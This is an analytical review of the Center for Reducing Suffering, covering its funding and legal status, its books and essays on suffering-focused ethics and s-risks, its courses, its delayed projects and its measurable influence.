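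CRS is legally based in the United States, although it keeps its accounts in pounds and asks large donors to send transfers to a British bank account. It had incorporated in Washington state by January 2022. Charity Navigator, an American site that rates charities, now lists it in the town of Colville as a 501(c)(3) organisation, a type of non-profit that pays no federal income tax on most of its income and can receive tax-deductible gifts. CRS also says it may be able to arrange tax deductions for large donations through an intermediary, which could help supporters in other countries.

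Charity Navigator does not rate CRS because it has not received the public data it needs. The missing rating is not a sign of wrongdoing, but it leaves donors to rely mainly on CRS's own reports, including the 2024 report, whose figures do not add up.

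## What has CRS produced, and who has taken it up?

CRS spends nearly all its money on salaries, and for most of its history those salaries have mainly paid for writing. Its output ranges from Vinding's 2020 book on ethics to a competition on space expansion, which CRS announced in *Essay contest* in late 2026. The books and essays are free to read online.

### The first three books

Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) argues that reducing suffering deserves special priority and discusses how best to do it. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), the book includes a moral realist case for minimising extreme suffering, which holds that doing so is objectively right, whatever anyone prefers. The book also argues that people can reach the same priority from many moral traditions. A CRS blog post that draws on the book argues from the Golden Rule that someone in unbearable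 pain would want others to set aside almost everything and help, so we should do the same for them. This is a good reason to treat agony as an emergency, but it doesn't tell us how to weigh one person's agony against the happiness of a million others, since the Golden Rule requires us to imagine being those people too.

*Reasoned Politics* (2022) applies Vinding's values to government. He divides political reasoning into two steps, first settling which values policy should serve and then using evidence to find out which policies serve them. If two voters both want hens to suffer less but disagree about whether a ban on cages would help, a study of farms could settle the question. Their disagreement with a third voter, who gives hens no weight at all, is about values, so the study would not resolve it.

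Vinding then takes the suffering of all sentient beings as his ethical foundation and looks for policies that would reduce the worst of it. A reader could accept the two steps and reject his policies, because the framework works with any values. This widens the book's potential audience, but it also means the framework doesn't support CRS's priorities over others.

Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* came out in October 2022. He wrote on the Center for Reducing Suffering blog that the book was mainly for longtermists in effective altruism, because they somewhat neglected s-risks and had no single comprehensive introduction to them. The book focuses on s-risks that are realistic and avoidable, argues that reducing them should be a top priority, and ends with what people can do.

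CRS later listed risks of this kind that it considers realistic (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). They include a global dictatorship that uses surveillance to make reform almost impossible, extremist beliefs built into powerful AI agents, and factory farming in space. Each extends something that already exists, which makes the list easier to take seriously, but the list doesn't show how likely any of them is to reach an astronomical scale.

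### Essays from the same years

Some of Vinding's essays complicate the case for s-risks. In February 2021 he argued that most discussions consider only how much suffering human civilisation might cause. If alien civilisations could also create s-risks, humans might prevent some of them, so our impact could be very good as well as very bad. This weakens the simple argument that humans should stay at home because they might spread suffering through space. Vinding's argument depends on there being aliens whom our descendants could influence, and there is no evidence of any so far.

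Another essay, from December 2022, draws on a study by Caviola and colleagues of how people judge populations of happy and unhappy individuals. Participants tended to give misery somewhat more weight than equally intense happiness. Vinding argued that ordinary views therefore imply, on average, that we should prioritize preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. A slight asymmetry alone would not justify this priority for someone who expects far more happiness than suffering. The argument therefore depends heavily on how people's judgements change as the numbers grow, which the essay discusses as "asymmetric scope sensitivity".

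Vinding also spent much of 2022 replying to academic philosophers, including Toby Ord, Johan Gustafsson and Richard Yetter Chappell. In September he responded to the evolutionary asymmetry objection. A deadly injury typically reduces an animal's number of offspring by more than a successful mating increases it, so evolution may have made us feel pain more strongly than pleasure. Our intuition that suffering matters more could reflect this history, and the best possible pleasures might be as intense as the worst possible pains. The objection is awkward for Vinding because he had appealed to evolution himself when he doubted the intuition that a happy hermit should want to go on living, and if evolution distorts our intuitions about welfare, it may do so in both directions.

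### Is happiness good in itself?

Ajantaival's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) collects essays on axiologies, or theories of what makes one outcome better than another, that count only what is bad. Most axiologies add up the good in an outcome and subtract the bad. In a minimalist axiology, the best possible outcome is one that contains nothing bad. Negative utilitarianism is the minimalist view about suffering, but other minimalist views count different bads, such as unmet needs. A minimalist can still value friendship and music highly, because they relieve loneliness and help people stay well enough to help others.

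A minimalist who simply adds up suffering must sometimes prefer a small hell to a near-paradise. If a billion people in the near-paradise each have one unit of mild discomfort, and ten people in the hell each suffer a million units, the near-paradise contains a billion units of suffering and the hell only ten million. Vinding responded to this objection in 2021 by comparing it with the repugnant conclusions of other views. For instance, anyone who thinks happiness can make up for any suffering must accept any number of hells if enough happy people live elsewhere. Minimalists can avoid this conclusion about the near-paradise by giving extreme suffering absolute priority over mild discomfort, but then they have to say where extreme suffering begins.

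Knutsson and Vinding made a broader case in their *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, from August 2024. They find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. On their picture a life can be flawed or flawless but never better than flawless, and empty space lacks nothing. They know that this is controversial, and their other arguments don't need it:

- A victim of severe suffering may find it unbearable and reject the idea that anything could make up for it. Others, including many animals, cannot consent at all.
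- Relieving agony is urgent, whereas giving more pleasure to someone with no problems is not. We call the first kind of situation an emergency and never the second.
- Failing to prevent suffering leaves a victim. If we fail to create a happy person, nobody exists who has lost out.

The argument from urgency seems the strongest, as people with very different values can accept it. But it supports giving suffering priority, which is weaker than the claim that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering. One difficulty with the appeal to the victim's judgement is that people sometimes decide years later that a terrible experience was worth going through, and it is not obvious which judgement should count. The third argument will not persuade someone who thinks an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

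Knutsson and Vinding also reject the charge that suffering-focused views favour killing. They argue that even someone who cares only about minimising suffering has reason to stay alive if they can prevent enough of it in others, and that many suffering-focused views include rights that forbid killing. They are right about suffering-focused views as a group, but their defence of the strictest view makes the value of a person's life depend on how much suffering that person can prevent.

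### From writing to teaching

CRS began to look for a wider audience in 2023. It launched a newsletter, a starting page for newcomers and a YouTube channel, and in April it released *Avoiding the Worst* as an audiobook. The following year, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2024* (2024), it gave away 250 copies of the book at an effective altruism conference in London, more than 100 books at a Nordic one, and thousands in all, including digital copies. CRS said it would now focus more on practical themes, accessible content and community building.

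The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Announcing a New S-Risk Introductory Fellowship* (2024) described a free online programme that would take two to four hours a week for six weeks. It covered the arguments for and against focusing on s-risks, AI safety, political institutions, careers, and how to stay mentally healthy while thinking about these subjects. CRS wanted the curriculum to be broader than that of CLR's existing fellowship, and hoped that some graduates would go on to CLR's programme. The first round began on 2 September 2024 and the second in February 2026.

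The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2026), a separate course, ran from 13 July to 23 August 2026. It offered about 50 to 60 places in small discussion groups, with two to three hours of reading a week. One of the six weeks covered objections to these views and whether their neglect is due to good arguments or to bias. Students could also write a memo or paper and get feedback on it.

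CRS does not appear to have published how many people finished any of these courses or what they did next. It extended the application deadlines for both 2026 programmes, possibly because fewer suitable people had applied than it hoped, though organisers often extend deadlines for other reasons. The best test of the fellowships would be how many graduates go on to CLR's programme or do research of their own.

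CRS also surveyed people interested in reducing suffering, asking which programmes they would join, what might stop them and whether they would like to lead something. The five-minute survey closed on 15 February 2026. CRS said it had received "some great responses" and would use them to set priorities, but it does not seem to have released the results.

Vinding's last book at CRS, *Compassionate Purpose* (2026), fits this turn towards a wider public. It combines self-help with ethics. Vinding argues that people who look after their motivation, habits and relationships will be better at reducing extreme suffering and less likely to burn out. He presents the book as the personal part of a series whose earlier volumes covered ethics and politics. It is much less demanding for new readers than the others, because they could find the advice useful without accepting any particular view about happiness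 or the far future.

In late 2025 CRS also started a Substack newsletter with weekly posts for general readers. Early posts explained suffering-focused ethics, and many later ones dealt with AI. Stewart, for example, wrote about the lack of attention to animals in the rules and institutions that govern AI. This topic is close to the work of Sentient Futures, in which he and Roy-Stang had both been involved.

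By December 2026 CRS was putting more emphasis on research again. It had published a list of open questions about AI and space, and it planned to start a working group, the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange, in January 2027. It was also trying to raise $100,000 by March to hire one or two researchers, who would look for ways to reduce s-risks through the governance of AI or space. This makes sense given how fast AI is advancing, and it suggests that CRS doesn't think it can rely on readers and course graduates to produce this research soon enough.

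### Late and missing projects

CRS has been fairly open about its plans, so it is possible to compare them with what happened.

| Plan | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoned Politics* | 2021 | Came out in March 2022 |
| Website on rights for artificial beings | 2021 | No sign of a launch |
| *Minimalist Axiologies* | Early 2024 | Came out in July 2024 |
| *Compassionate Purpose* | 2024 | Came out in 2026 |
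| Video course on s-risks | Early 2024 | Moved to early 2025, then missing from the plans for 2026 |
| Podcast with the team's views | 2024 | Articles read aloud, until March 2024 |
| Second s-risk fellowship | 2025 | Began in February 2026 |
| Course on suffering-focused ethics | 2025 | Began in July 2026 |
| Registration as a charity | 2023 | Tax-exempt in the United States; a British charity, planned for 2025, is missing from the plans for 2026 |

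The books came out late, but CRS did worse with projects that needed other skills. In its plans for 2026, CRS says only that it will "explore" formats such as video, although an August 2026 copy of its *Help us Reduce Suffering! End-of-Year Fundraiser* still told donors to look forward to the video course. A November 2025 listing of *The Reducing Suffering Podcast* shows no episode after 13 March 2024. The later courses did go ahead once CRS had hired Roy-Stang to work on programmes.

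The most important of the missing projects is probably the one on artificial sentience. In 2020 CRS wanted to know whether it was a good time to argue for the moral consideration of artificial minds, and which framings would be best given the different types of s-risk. If the answers were favourable, it might launch a website in 2021. By January 2022 the plan had become to "keep exploring" the subject. Vinding wrote an essay in 2023 on whether digital minds will outnumber biological ones in expectation, and the Substack covered AI welfare and basic rights for AIs in 2026.

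By then others had made the subject much more prominent. One of the Substack posts discusses *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 paper by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, who argue that AI welfare is already a real issue for research and policy. CRS identified the question early but did little to shape the debate. Caution may have been reasonable, because CRS had planned to check first whether advocacy would help, and a badly framed campaign could have set the cause back.

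### How much influence has CRS had?

In his 2020 question-and-answer session, Baumann said that CRS would have succeeded if, after ten years, s-risk research had become established beyond a few effective altruists, and failed if the ideas had never caught on. One participant pointed out that other people might be responsible for such a success. Six years later, this is still the main difficulty in judging CRS's influence.

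The clearest case of uptake is *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), an article published in April of the year CRS was founded. Althaus and Baumann began with the highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators who helped cause some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They argued that such people could also damage the long-term future by escalating international conflicts or by gaining control of technology such as advanced AI or whole brain emulation (running a person's mind on a computer). They proposed developing better measures of malevolent traits, keeping those traits out of AI training environments, and making sure that anyone chosen for emulation scores low on them.

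80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, built a problem profile around the article. The profile, *Risks from malevolent actors*, says that the problem could be among the best to work on for the long-term future, but that 80,000 Hours knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas. The topic also has its own entry on the EA Forum, where several further posts on defining and measuring malevolence had appeared by late 2024. CLR's fellowship covers the topic too.

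CRS deserves only part of the credit, since Althaus worked at CLR and CRS was at most a few months old when the article appeared. The article's success also doesn't show that people have accepted a focus on s-risks, because anyone worried about dictators or human extinction has reason to care about malevolent leaders.

*Avoiding the Worst* is better evidence for CRS's own influence. CRS reported that 80,000 Hours had added the book to its page on s-risks, and that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had added it to its recommended resources. Baumann also discussed it on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology. At least one outside reader, Rozas, engaged with the argument in detail, in a review that criticised its use of expected value. But most of this attention came from effective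 altruism and groups close to it, the audience Baumann had written for.

Votes on the EA Forum are similar but weaker evidence. In a late 2025 copy of the forum's page on CRS, the announcement of *Avoiding the Worst* had 293 points, far more than any other post listed. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* had 105, *Reasoned Politics* 99 and *Minimalist Axiologies* 60. Roy-Stang's announcements of the survey and the 2026 courses had 10 to 20 points each. The drop in points doesn't show that support for CRS has collapsed, because readers can vote for a book without opening it and a notice about a course will naturally attract less interest than a new book.

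Judging by endorsements, *Compassionate Purpose* has reached furthest outside the movement. The philosopher Peter Singer told people to read it because it might change their lives, and several psychologists praised it, including Steven Hayes, who helped to develop a well-known form of psychotherapy. But it is also the CRS book least concerned with s-risks, so the psychologists' recommendations do not help to establish s-risk research, which was Baumann's test.

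There is less evidence of uptake in academia. Vinding has written many replies to philosophers, but these don't show that the philosophers follow CRS's work. The annual reviews for 2022 and 2023 list publications, podcasts and conferences but don't count citations.

Even a clear rise in interest would be hard to trace to CRS. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported at the end of 2022 that it had held calls or meetings with more than 150 people interested in reducing s-risks, and it ran an introductory fellowship before CRS did. Philosophers also reach similar conclusions through their own work. Mogensen has presented an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it.

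Aaron Bergman's prize-winning essay, which *Essays on Longtermism competition winners* summarises, raises the same problem. Bergman argues that utilitarians need not accept that enough happiness can make up for any suffering, and that longtermists should focus on preventing catastrophic suffering from becoming permanent. This is very close to CRS's position, but he could have reached it through CRS's books, Tomasik's much older essays or his own thinking, and the summary doesn't show which.
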